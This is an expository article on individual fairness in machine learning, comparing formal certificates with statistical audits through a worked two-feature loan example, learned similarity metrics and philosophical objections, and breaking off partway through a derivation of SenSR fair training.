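# Certified individual fairness in training, and how its guarantees compare with statistical audits

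## What individual fairness requires, and what a certificate and an audit each assert

Individual fairness requires a model that makes or informs decisions about people to give similar outputs to similar people. The idea belongs to algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning research that deals with discrimination by software in decisions such as lending, hiring and criminal sentencing. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defined it mathematically, and later work has mostly kept or adapted this definition.

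Researchers check this requirement with certificates and audits. A certificate is a guarantee, derived mathematically from the model itself, that a stated fairness property holds for a stated set of inputs or populations. Some training methods are designed to produce a model that comes with one. An audit tests a finished model on sampled data, with a stated probability of error. The literature uses these terms more loosely. In *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) developed an audit in this sense, but they write that passing it lets one "certify" how a model will behave.

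### The definition

Dwork and colleagues start from a distance between people that depends on the task. Two loan applicants with the same income, savings and repayment history might stand close together under it, whatever their race. Later authors call such a distance a fair metric: it ignores differences which should not matter to the decision. Features such as race or gender, which should not change the output, are sensitive attributes. In the form that Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, use, a model $h$ is individually fair if

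$$d_y(h(x_1), h(x_2)) \le L\, d_x(x_1, x_2) \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2,$$

where $d_x$ is the fair metric, $d_y$ is a distance between outputs and $L$ is a fixed number. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It caps how fast the output can change as one moves from person to person.

The 2011 paper has no separate $L$ because scaling the metric has the same effect. Its classifier is randomised, so it assigns each person a probability of each outcome. Under one of the paper's two measures of output distance, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of approval. An ordinary yes-or-no rule with a sharp cut-off can break this limit, since two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

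The property must hold for all pairs of possible inputs, so a single offending pair breaks it, even if no such pair ever applies for a loan. It is easy to satisfy if the model doesn't have to be useful, because giving everyone the same output is enough. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the smallest loss among those that satisfy the property, and show that this problem can be written as a linear program. They leave the choice of metric to others, ideally a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and want the metric to be public.

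Group fairness, the more widely used family of definitions, compares statistics across groups. Statistical parity, for example, requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. It needs no metric and is easy to measure, but it doesn't protect any particular person. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes a lender that approves a random 30% of "purple" applicants and the 30% of "green" applicants with the most savings. The shares match, but a purple applicant with large savings may be rejected while an equally wealthy green applicant is approved. Dwork and colleagues give a worse case, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority, meets parity, and builds up a record that seems to justify later discrimination. Individual fairness, in turn, guarantees parity between two groups only when they are already close under the metric, meaning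 that one could turn the first group into the second by moving people short distances.

### A loan model with two features

A small example makes the definitions easier to compare. A lender knows two numbers about each applicant. The sensitive direction, $x_1$, is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and one can think of it as a feature that tracks membership of a protected group. Ability to repay, $x_2$, is uniform on $[0, 1]$ and independent of $x_1$. The lender approves when

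$$t\,x_1 + 2x_2 - 1 \ge 0.$$

The number $t$ is the weight on the sensitive direction. Model A has $t = 0.4$ and Model B has $t = 0.02$. If $t$ were 0, the lender would approve everyone whose $x_2$ is at least 0.5.

For an applicant with fixed $x_2$, the score ranges from $2x_2 - 1 - t$ to $2x_2 - 1 + t$ as $x_1$ varies over its whole range. The decision can flip when zero lies between those two values, which happens for $x_2$ between $(1-t)/2$ and $(1+t)/2$. Under Model A, this interval is 0.3 to 0.7. Since $x_2$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, changing $x_1$ alone can flip the decision for 40% of applicants. Under Model B, the interval is 0.49 to 0.51 and the flip rate is 2%.

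Galhotra and colleagues call the same quantity the causal discrimination score: the share of inputs for which changing only the sensitive characteristics can change the decision. They also prove that the gap in approval rates between groups is never larger than this score when both are computed over every possible combination of features. In the loan model, the score equals the gap between applicants at the two extremes of $x_1$, because a higher $x_1$ always helps. Model A approves 30% of applicants at $x_1 = -1$ and 70% at $x_1 = 1$; Model B approves 49% and 51%. A lender that favoured high $x_1$ among some applicants and low $x_1$ among others could reduce the group gap to zero without lowering the score.

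Neither model meets the original definition if the fair metric ignores $x_1$ completely. Two applicants with the same $x_2$ are then at distance zero, so their scores must be identical whatever $L$ is, and any nonzero $t$ prevents this.

### The versions that later work certifies

Most certificates concern a narrower or more flexible condition than the Lipschitz one. The narrowest is attribute-only fairness, which counts two people as similar only when all their other features are identical. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, write it as $f(x, s_1) = f(x, s_2)$ for all values $x$ of the ordinary features and all values $s_1, s_2$ of the sensitive ones. It covers every possible person but compares each only with people who share the same ordinary features. A model can therefore satisfy it while approving one applicant and rejecting another whose income differs by one dollar.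 The model can also still use a proxy such as a postal code, because a postal code counts as an ordinary feature.

In the loan model, attribute-only fairness compares applicants with equal $x_2$. Both A and B violate it because at $x_2 = 0.5$ their decisions depend only on $x_1$. Since the property is yes-or-no, it doesn't distinguish A from B, although A flips twenty times as many decisions.

The epsilon-delta version allows for degrees. In the notation of Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, a model $f$ has the property if, for every pair of inputs,

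$$d_{\text{fair}}(x', x'') \le \epsilon \implies |f(x') - f(x'')| \le \delta.$$

It covers all pairs within $\epsilon$ of each other and demands nothing about pairs further apart. Nor does it tighten as people get closer, which the Lipschitz condition does. Two applicants at a tenth of $\epsilon$ may still differ by the full $\delta$. (The letters are a trap for anyone comparing papers. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, use $\delta$ for the distance between people and $\epsilon$ for the difference in outputs.)

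Benussi and colleagues took this formulation from John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), who let each set of features have its own threshold in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*. Attribute-only fairness is the special case in which the threshold is unlimited for the sensitive attributes and zero for the rest. A mixed version between the two lets sensitive attributes change freely and each other feature change a little, such as age by a few years. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) treat this version as the more practical one in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*.

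The mixed version separates the two loan models when applied to the score. Let $x_1$ change freely and let $x_2$ change by up to 0.01. The score can then move by at most $2t + 0.02$, which is 0.82 for Model A and 0.06 for Model B. With $\delta = 0.1$, B passes and A fails. But 0.01 and 0.1 are choices, and with $\delta = 0.05$ both models would fail. The mixed version doesn't work when applied to the decision alone, because applicants at $x_2 = 0.499$ and $x_2 = 0.501$ fall on opposite sides of the cut-off even when $t = 0$. Even a rule that ignores $x_1$ entirely would therefore fail. Benussi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing class probabilities.

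A third version, from Yurochkin and colleagues, requires the model's average loss, a measure of how badly its outputs fit the true outcomes, to stay below a bound for every population that can be made from the data by replacing people with similar people within a fixed total budget. This version doesn't protect any particular pair. Yurochkin and colleagues stress that it detects only aggregate violations, so the average can hide severe harm to a handful of applicants. The definition also depends on accuracy, because the loss compares the output for the replacement with the original person's true label. A lender that rejected everybody would satisfy Dwork's condition but could fail this one.

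### What a certificate establishes

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes verifying individual fairness as checking whether any two similar inputs have outputs that differ by more than the tolerance. For the pairwise versions of the property, a certificate is a proof that no such pair exists within some stated set, and its value depends heavily on that set.

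A local guarantee covers the people similar to one given person. Consider an applicant with $x_2 = 0.6$, and count as similar everyone who differs only in $x_1$. Under Model B the score stays between 0.18 and 0.22, which proves that the lender approves this applicant whatever $x_1$ is. Under Model A the score runs from −0.2 to 0.6, so no proof is possible. A proof like this exists for 60% of applicants under A and 98% under B, which is 100% minus each model's flip rate. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) reports its results the same way, as the percentage of people in a test set for whom the proof succeeds. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes FairProof, a system that issues each client a certificate for their own decision. FairProof issues certificates only as clients arrive, so it gives no guarantee before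 deployment.

A global guarantee covers every possible input. It implies the local guarantee for each person, but local guarantees for a finite list of people don't cover anyone else. Neither loan model can have a global certificate of attribute-only fairness. Wicker and colleagues call global certification the gold standard, but they object that it must also hold for absurd cases, such as a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan.

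Distributional guarantees cover all populations near a given one. For each person, Wicker and colleagues take the largest output gap between that person and anyone similar. They average these gaps over the population and bound the average for every population within a set distance of the observed one. The bound covers people who are not in the data without having to cover the whole input space, but it doesn't guarantee fairness to each individual, because an average can be small even if a few people have large gaps. This average doesn't depend on the true label, unlike the average loss of Yurochkin and colleagues, although both papers discuss distributional fairness.

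The program that searches for the proof is called a verifier. John and colleagues name two desirable properties, soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never declares an unfair model fair, and a complete one, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a genuine bad pair. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so Zhang and Sun list three possible results: verified, falsified and undecided.

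A sound verifier can therefore err only by failing to prove a property that is true. This usually happens because it replaces an exact calculation with a conservative one. Benussi and colleagues compute a number $\delta^*$ that is at least as large as the true worst output difference. If $\delta^*$ is below the tolerance, the model is certainly fair by that standard. If it is above, the model may be unfair or the estimate may be loose.

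Ma and colleagues use a tiny network to show how loose interval bounds can be. Computing an interval for each neuron in turn gives a lowest possible output of −1.8 for a set of similar people. No input can produce that output, because it would require two neurons to equal 14 at the same time, which never happens. The true minimum is −0.6. If the cut-off for approval were −1, the network would approve everyone in the set, but the interval calculation would fail to prove it. For a related reason, the share of people Ruoss and colleagues can certify is generally lower, as they note, than the share the model treats fairly. A low certified share is therefore weak evidence of unfairness unless the verifier is complete or has found actual pairs of similar people whom the model treats differently.

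John and colleagues show that exact verification is NP-hard when the model is a polynomial of degree two or more, so no known method runs in polynomial time in the worst case. Their verifier for linear classifiers is sound and complete, but it can take exponential time in the worst case. The loan model is linear and has only two continuous features, so one can verify it exactly by hand.

A proof of this kind has no sampling error, although some certificates rely on random sampling of the model and so have a small probability of failure. The proof holds for these weights, this metric and these thresholds, but it does not establish that the property was the right one to prove. If the metric overlooks a proxy for race, the theorem is still correct, but it relies on the wrong notion of similarity.

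### What an audit establishes

An auditor has a sample of people and some access to the model, often only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020) gives the reasoning behind one line of audits. If a model is fair, replacing people with similar people cannot raise its average loss by much, so a large rise is evidence of unfairness. Maity and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis test. Their null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data contradict it, is that the relative increase in loss, averaged over the population, stays within a tolerance the auditor picks. An audit's audit value is the population quantity it estimates.

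Such a test makes a Type I error when it rejects a model that is fair by the test's standard, and a Type II error when it fails to reject one that is not.

Suppose a regulator tolerates a flip rate of up to 5% in the loan model. The auditor draws 100 applicants at random, submits each of them once with $x_1 = -1$ and once with $x_1 = 1$, and rejects the model if ten or more decisions flip. A model with a flip rate of exactly 5%, the worst the regulator accepts, fails this audit 2.8% of the time, which is the Type I error rate. Model A, at 40%, is practically certain to fail, and Model B, at 2%, is practically certain to pass. But a model at 6% passes 92% of the time, a Type II error rate of 92%. The auditor can set the Type I error rate in advance, while the Type II error rate depends on the sample size and on how far the model is over the limit.

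Trouble near the limit also occurs outside this toy example. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) audits group fairness by querying a model one person at a time and stopping when there is enough evidence. When a model's group gap was close to the tolerance, the audit often could not reach a conclusion within a realistic number of queries.

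The "known" probability of error is exact in some audits and approximate in others. The loan audit's error rate is exact because the audit counts flips among independent draws. Maity and colleagues control the Type I error only asymptotically, meaning that the rate is guaranteed to stay within its limit as the sample grows without bound but is approximate at any actual sample size. Pitsiorlas and colleagues likewise do not claim exact finite-sample guarantees for their stopping rule. An audit's result also depends on the search for similar people. In the loan model, the two extremes of $x_1$ reveal every possible flip, but in a neural network the auditor has to search for a similar person on whom the model does worse. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that their test can detect only what this search finds.

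A model can pass an audit and still treat some people unfairly. Model B correctly passes at a 5% tolerance, even though its decision depends on $x_1$ for one applicant in fifty. A sample of 100 would include none of those applicants about 13% of the time. A larger sample reduces that chance, but never to zero, and a model with a much smaller $t$ would need a far larger sample to show any flip. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) states more generally that sampling cannot guarantee the Lipschitz condition for all pairs, because the sample lacks information that no amount of computing power can replace.

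## Deciding who counts as similar

Every certificate and audit starts from a decision about who counts as similar. Model A's flip rate of 40% is evidence of unfairness only if applicants who differ in $x_1$ alone deserve the same decision. If $x_1$ measured past defaults instead, the same flip rate would be a normal result of credit scoring. A developer or auditor can write the similarity relation as a rule, estimate it from data, or collect it from human judges.

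### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Attribute-only fairness is the easiest relation to write down, and a model can satisfy it without any special training. Suppose a model never receives the sensitive attribute $s$. Its output is then some function $g(x)$ of the ordinary features, so

$$f(x, s_1) = g(x) = f(x, s_2)$$

for every $x$ and every pair of values $s_1, s_2$. This is a global guarantee, and it is exact. A certificate of attribute-only fairness therefore adds information only when the model takes the sensitive attribute as an input.

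But other features can stand in for the missing one. Suppose the lender deletes $x_1$ from Model A but turns each applicant's postcode into a number $p$. Neighbourhoods are segregated, so $p$ equals $x_1$ for 90% of applicants. For the other 10%, $p$ is drawn independently from the same range. The lender approves when $0.4p + 2x_2 - 1 \ge 0$.

Changing $x_1$ while holding $p$ and $x_2$ fixed never changes the decision, so the flip rate is zero. But the lender approves 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32% of applicants at $x_1 = -1$, and 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68% at $x_1 = 1$. The gap is 36 percentage points, compared with 40 under Model A. If the fair metric ignores postcode as well, the flip rate returns to 40%.

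In real data too, a network's predictions can be unaffected by race and gender themselves but still depend on features correlated with them. The Adult dataset describes about 45,000 people and is usually used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Yurochkin and colleagues removed race, gender and a linear predictor of gender from the features before training a network. Switching a person's race or gender then never changed the prediction, but switching "husband" to "wife" changed it for 13% of people, only slightly fewer than the 15% for a network trained on all the features. Maity and colleagues trained an Adult network that received neither race nor gender, so it met attribute-only fairness for both. Their audit used a metric that also discounts features correlated with race and gender, and the network failed it in all ten repetitions.

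### Rules written by experts

An expert can state similarity as a logical formula, as in the mixed version of the property for the loan model. A formula is attractive because anyone can read it and object to it.

Similarity is harder to define for text. The usual rule uses a list of words to replace a mention of one group with a mention of another, and requires the same output for both sentences. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, point out that such a rule turns "white house" into "black house", a change that has nothing to do with fairness. It can also pair sentences that deserve different treatment. Complaining that a film is "so old" is harmless, but complaining that it is "so gay" is an insult, so a filter for toxic comments should treat the two differently.

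Rules of this kind also cover only the cases their author thought of. Dorner and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier to treat both sentences in a pair alike, using pairs built from a list of 50 identity terms. The classifier gave both sentences the same label in 98.3% of new pairs built from that list, but in only 86.3% of pairs that a language model had rewritten more freely. An ordinary classifier did so in 76.7% of the rewritten pairs, so some of the fairness carried over to them.

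### Directions learned from data

Most learned metrics for numerical features are Mahalanobis distances, which have the form

$$d_x(x, x')^2 = (x - x')^\top \Sigma\, (x - x').$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ sets how much a difference in each direction counts. Yurochkin and colleagues choose $\Sigma = I - P$, where $P$ projects onto a "sensitive subspace", a set of directions that the metric should ignore. Two people who differ only within that subspace are at distance zero. Defining the metric therefore requires finding the subspace.

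If the sensitive attribute is known for at least some people, one can train a classifier to predict it from the other features. The classifier's coefficients point in the direction along which its prediction changes fastest, and $P$ removes that direction. For Adult, Yurochkin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for gender and removed the direction of its coefficients and the gender and race columns. Maity and colleagues fitted one classifier for gender and another for race. In the postcode example, a classifier for group membership would put all its weight on $p$, since $x_2$ is unrelated to group. The resulting metric would ignore postcode and expose the bias that attribute-only fairness misses.

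It works neatly because $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$. If one group had less ability to repay on average, perhaps because of past discrimination, the classifier would also put some weight on $x_2$, and the metric would partly ignore ability to repay. Whether that is a mistake or a correction depends on what one thinks the lender owes people whom past discrimination left poorer.

A different method needs no sensitive attribute, only a group of examples that everyone agrees are comparable. Names are the standard case, since a person's name should not affect how software reads a review or a CV. Language software represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, model an embedding as

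$$\varphi = A u + B v + \text{noise},$$

where $u$ holds the sensitive attributes and $v$ the relevant ones. Within a comparable group $v$ hardly varies, so most of the variation comes from $Au$. Their method subtracts the group's average and applies singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds the directions of greatest variation. It then projects those directions out.

After 1,200 popular baby names were used to remove 50 directions from the embeddings, five of seven racial, gender and age associations lost statistical significance, including three between African-American names and unpleasant words. Harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, remained. The names were not enough to remove the link between mathematics and male terms.

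The weak point is the assumption that the group really is comparable. Mukherjee and colleagues bound the error in the estimated $\Sigma$ by a term that shrinks as the sample grows plus a term that doesn't. The permanent term is

$$b = \left(\frac{\lambda_{\min}(AA^\top)}{\lVert BB^\top + \sigma^2 I\rVert} - 1\right)^{-1}.$$

The fraction compares the weakest sensitive variation with the strongest variation of any other kind, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. $b$ is about 0.11 when the ratio is ten and 1 when it is two. At 1 the bound is useless, because two projection matrices can never differ by more than 1 in this norm. More data doesn't help if the group is badly chosen.

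For cases like that, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest learning from pairs labelled comparable or not comparable, which is less efficient but handles mixed groups better. On Adult, they labelled two people comparable if they had opposite genders and fell in the same income bracket. Used with SenSR, the fair-training method of Yurochkin and colleagues, the metric learned from these pairs raised agreement between predictions for husbands and wives from 93.4% to 96.6%. But the rule judges similarity by recorded income, so if women are paid less than equally qualified men, it places them further from those men.

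### Asking people

Human judges could in principle supply the metric. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagines an arbiter who knows the field, has no explicit biases and can recognise similarity without being able to describe it. People find it hard to say numerically how different two applicants are, so Ilvento mostly asks the arbiter whether person $a$ is closer to $b$ or to $c$. Sorting $N$ people by their distance from one reference person takes about $N \log N$ of these questions, and a few numerical answers then set the scale.

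Suppose the arbiter places $x$ at 0.5 from the reference person and $y$ at 0.3. By the triangle inequality, $x$ and $y$ are at least 0.2 apart, and Ilvento uses 0.2 as their distance. This estimate never overstates the true distance (apart from a small rounding error), so a model that is fair under it is also fair under the arbiter's own metric. But it makes the fairness requirement stricter, because two people who are both 0.4 from the reference get distance zero, although they may be as much as 0.8 apart. A certificate based on these distances is still valid, but an audit that uses them could reject a fair model for treating two rather different people differently.

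Ilvento's main results assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, allow for mistakes. In their model, the chance that a judge says $i$ is closer to $k$ than to $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(d^2(i,k) - d^2(i,j)\big)}.$$

A judge is equally likely to give either answer when the two squared distances are equal, and is right 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Olson and colleagues prove that their algorithm, once it has run long enough, recovers the true Mahalanobis matrix with an error of order $1/n$ for $n$ people. But they assume that judges answer questions about a fixed share of all possible triples. With 100 people there are 970,200 ordered triples, so a share of one in ten means about 97,000 questions. The judges' mistakes must also be random. If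 most judges share a prejudice, the algorithm will learn it as part of the metric.

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) requires less from experts, who say only which pairs of people are equally deserving. It treats even these judgements as subjective and noisy.

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to assess 200 defendants. (COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending.) One participant would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, while others would have granted it to none of theirs. Similarity metrics fitted to the risk ratings were clearly better than plain Euclidean distance at reproducing which defendants the participants had rated closer together, but only slightly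 better at predicting the ratings themselves. Participants also saw each defendant's demographic details, so a metric fitted to their ratings could reproduce any racial bias in them.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) had ten annotators judge the similarity of 500 pairs of COMPAS defendants, with race hidden, for each of two groups. Agreement was moderate, at 0.549 for African-American defendants and 0.512 for Caucasian ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Taking a majority vote hides how much the annotators disagreed.

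Dorner and colleagues found more agreement about text. Nine workers judged each of 720 sentence pairs, and a majority wanted equal treatment for more than 93% of them. A classifier trained on 5,490 judged pairs was still poor at identifying the exceptions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of pair, was 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. They warn against using their labels directly in high-stakes applications, since the workers were neither experts in discrimination law nor the people affected.

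A survey may also fail to settle which attributes to ignore. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 participants pairs of defendants with similar criminal records and opposite risk predictions. Some participants saw only the criminal history, while others also saw race, sex or age. The share of "fair" ratings ranged from 54% to 58%, with no significant difference between conditions. In written comments, participants often dismissed race and sex as irrelevant but used age to justify their answers. The researchers then drew on constitutional law and crime statistics to conclude that a similarity measure for reoffending should account for age and sex but ignore race. Yurochkin and colleagues, in contrast, ignore sex when measuring similarity for income prediction. These positions are compatible because the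 metric is supposed to depend on the task, but neither could have been derived from the survey data alone.

### How much difference is acceptable

Besides defining who counts as similar, a specification has to set how far apart the scores of two similar people may be. Shah asked 60 people, half of them Black and half white, whether given gaps in risk scores were acceptable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median acceptable gap was 0.039 for Black respondents and 0.063 for white respondents, although a second way of summarising the answers did not establish a difference between the groups. Answers varied more within a group than between the two. By the second summary, the middle half of Black respondents set the limit between 0.020 and 0.100, so a certificate with a tolerance of 0.05 would satisfy some of them and not others.

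A model can also meet a tolerance on scores without changing any decision. Shah pulled every score from a trained COMPAS model towards 0.5, shrinking the gaps between scores to a tenth of their size. This removed every observed violation and left the decisions and the 68.1% accuracy unchanged, but it made the scores much less informative as probabilities.

The loan model has the same loophole. Under the mixed version of the property, Model A's scores for similar applicants could differ by 0.82, above the tolerance of 0.1. Dividing the scores by ten cuts the difference to 0.082, so Model A passes, but its decisions still flip for 40% of applicants. A certificate on scores therefore means little unless the scale of the scores is fixed or people use the scores directly.

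### When the metric is wrong

Maity and colleagues prove that a small error in the metric has a limited effect on their audit. If two metrics differ by an amount $\delta_d$, the relative increases in loss that the audit finds for any one person differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\,\delta_d}{L}}\;\frac{L_0\, D\, e^{LT}}{c}.$$

The penalty on distance during the audit's search for similar people is $\lambda$, $T$ is how long the search runs, and $D$ is the greatest distance between two inputs. $L$ limits how abruptly the search can change direction, $L_0$ limits how fast the loss can change, and $c$ is the smallest possible loss. The bound goes to zero as $\delta_d$ goes to zero, so a nearly correct metric gives a nearly correct null hypothesis.

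The guarantee is weak in practice. The factor $e^{LT}$ is already about 22,000 when $LT = 10$, and Maity and colleagues recommend long searches because short ones miss unfair models. They also show that the metric error becomes negligible for an audit of $n$ people if $\delta_d$ shrinks faster than $1/n$. Mukherjee and colleagues' estimation error shrinks only with the square root of the sample used to learn the metric. To make the metric error negligible under these two results, that sample must grow faster than $n^2$, which is a million for an audit of 1,000 people, and the permanent term $b$ must be zero. These are worst-case conditions, and an actual audit may tolerate a larger error.

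The simulation in the same paper is more encouraging. Maity and colleagues audited logistic regression models with two inputs, where the correct metric ignores the first input. When they rotated the ignored direction by 5 and 10 degrees, the audit began to reject models that put a large weight on the second, legitimate input, but it still identified zero weight on the first input as the fair choice.

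The loan model is more sensitive. Tilting the ignored direction by a small angle $\beta$ means that "similar" applicants also differ a little in $x_2$, and the flip rate becomes $|t + 2\tan\beta|$.

| Lending rule | Correct metric | Tilted by 5° | Tilted by 10° | Tilted by −10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores $x_1$ ($t = 0$) | 0% | 17.5% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Model A ($t = 0.4$) | 40% | – | – | 4.7% |

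A regulator who tolerates a flip rate of 5% would fail the lender that ignores $x_1$, even at a tilt of 5 degrees. With a tilt of 10 degrees the other way, the regulator would pass Model A, because an increase in $x_1$ then comes with a decrease in $x_2$ and the two nearly cancel in the score. Maity and colleagues' audit is easier to pass because it allows the model's loss to rise by 25% on average and their rotated metric still assigns some distance to movement in any direction.

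Rules with a sharp threshold can be even more fragile, because an arbitrarily small error in the metric can change whether two people count as similar. Shah considers two people with scores 0 and 1. If their distance is just under the threshold, they count as similar, and with a tolerance of 0.1 each score has to move by 0.45, but if it is just over, neither score has to change.

A metric can also be correct but too narrow. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a classifier to label words as positive or negative, and wanted it to give every personal name the same score. One version of their metric ignored the directions of 94 names that an expert might list, the same names they used in the evaluation. The other applied singular value decomposition to about 11,000 baby names, only 32 of which were on the list. They also tested beyond names by comparing the scores of two sentences, one that suggested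 going out for Italian food and one for Mexican food.

| Gap in sentiment score | Ordinary training | Expert's 94 names | 11,000 baby names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (names) | 7.01 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Gender (names) | 5.59 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Cuisine (sentences) | 4.10 | 1.11 | 0.23 |

The expert's list gave the smaller gaps on names but a cuisine gap almost five times as large. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting. The cuisine check used only one pair of sentences, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows that testing on the examples that define the metric can make the wrong metric look better.

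### The objection that the metric does the moral work

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Fleisher (2021) argues that individual fairness cannot be a definition of fairness. A lender that rejects everybody treats similar people similarly, but that is not enough to make it fair. Fleisher's more serious objection is that the definition is circular, because one must already have judged what fairness requires to say which differences between two people are relevant. In the postcode example, the verdict depends on whether the lender may use postcodes, and the instruction to treat similar people similarly does not help settle that.

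Proponents had partly accepted this from the start. Dwork and colleagues left the choice of metric to others and asked for it to be public, which kept the moral judgement visible and separate from the mathematics. Mukherjee and colleagues, writing before Fleisher, start from the premise that people agree about fairness more than they disagree. A metric based on that agreement can at least reduce the biases that everybody recognises. This defence is reasonable where names affect sentiment scores, but much weaker for bail, where Wang and colleagues' jurors disagreed so widely.

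Ilvento's human arbiter is another way to avoid this circularity, since a person may recognise an unfair comparison without having a theory of fairness. Fleisher objects that metrics learned from people risk encoding implicit bias. Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit bias, but judges don't notice their own implicit bias, and adding more judges removes only the errors they don't share.

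In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that fairness notions should rest on comparisons, and that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence, such as a single pair of similar applicants who received different decisions. Accepting this still leaves open which comparisons count.

The circularity objection is strong against individual fairness as a definition of fairness. It is weaker against certificates and audits, which need only a stated similarity relation and can be useful to anyone who accepts that relation. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several for reducing algorithmic bias.

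His remaining objection is to the metric itself, because some values have no common measure. An employer may find a creative candidate and a careful one neither better nor worse than each other. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher test score for one would settle the choice, but here it doesn't. A distance is a single number, so it needs an exchange rate between creativity and care that may not exist. Attribute-only fairness avoids this difficulty by comparing only people who are equal in everything else, but that restriction also allows discrimination through the postcode.

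## Training against the worst nearby population, and the statistical bound behind it

A developer can use a fair metric to train a model as well as to evaluate one. Yurochkin and colleagues built SenSR (sensitive subspace robustness) for this kind of training. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on the people in the data, whereas SenSR lowers it on similar people for whom the model does worse. SenSR's guarantee concerns whole populations and relies on a random sample, so it holds with a stated probability and gets tighter as the sample grows.

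The idea comes from correspondence studies, in which investigators send employers the same CV under different names. SenSR automatically searches for the most damaging edits of this kind and trains the model on the edited examples.

### From similar people to nearby populations

SenSR first extends the fair metric from people to populations. Each person has features $x$ and a true label $y$. Changing someone's features costs the squared fair distance, and changing their label is forbidden:

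$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases} d_x(x,x')^2 & \text{if } y = y' \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The fair Wasserstein distance $W(P,Q)$ is the least average cost of turning population $P$ into population $Q$:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\big[c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big],$$

where $\Pi$ ranges over all ways of matching people in $P$ with people in $Q$. A model $h$ with loss $\ell$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-distributionally robustly fair if

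$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z,h)] \le \delta,$$

where $P_n$ is the sample and $Z = (x,y)$ is a person drawn from $P$. The number $\epsilon$ is a budget for the population as a whole. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ everybody can move a distance of 0.1, or 1% of people can move a distance of 1 while the rest stay where they are.

In the loan model, let the metric ignore $x_1$, so that only changes in $x_2$ count toward the distance between applicants. Let $y$ be 1 for applicants who would repay and −1 for the others, and use the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, where $s$ is the score. This loss never changes by more than the score does. Moving $x_1$ across its whole range changes the score by $2t$, so it raises the loss by at most 0.8 under Model A and 0.04 under Model B.

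The average rise is smaller. Suppose applicants repay exactly when $x_2 \ge 0.5$. The table shows how much the average loss rises when everyone moves to the worst $x_1$, with and without an additional budget of 0.01 for changing $x_2$.

| Lending rule | Largest possible rise from $x_1$ | Average rise from $x_1$ | Average rise with $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores $x_1$ ($t = 0$) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
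| Model B ($t = 0.02$) | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Model A ($t = 0.4$) | 0.8 | 0.165 | 0.27 |

Even the lender that ignores $x_1$ has a rise of 0.08, because the budget also allows small changes in ability to repay. A regulator who uses this measure therefore has to tolerate some rise. A limit of 0.1 would separate A from B, but it would barely distinguish B from a lender that ignores $x_1$.

### The unfair map and the training loop

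Searching over all nearby populations looks hopeless, but a duality theorem reduces it to a search for one number, $\lambda$:

$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z,h)] = \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{x}\big[\ell((x,y_i),h) - \lambda\, d_x(x,x_i)^2\big]\Big\}.$$

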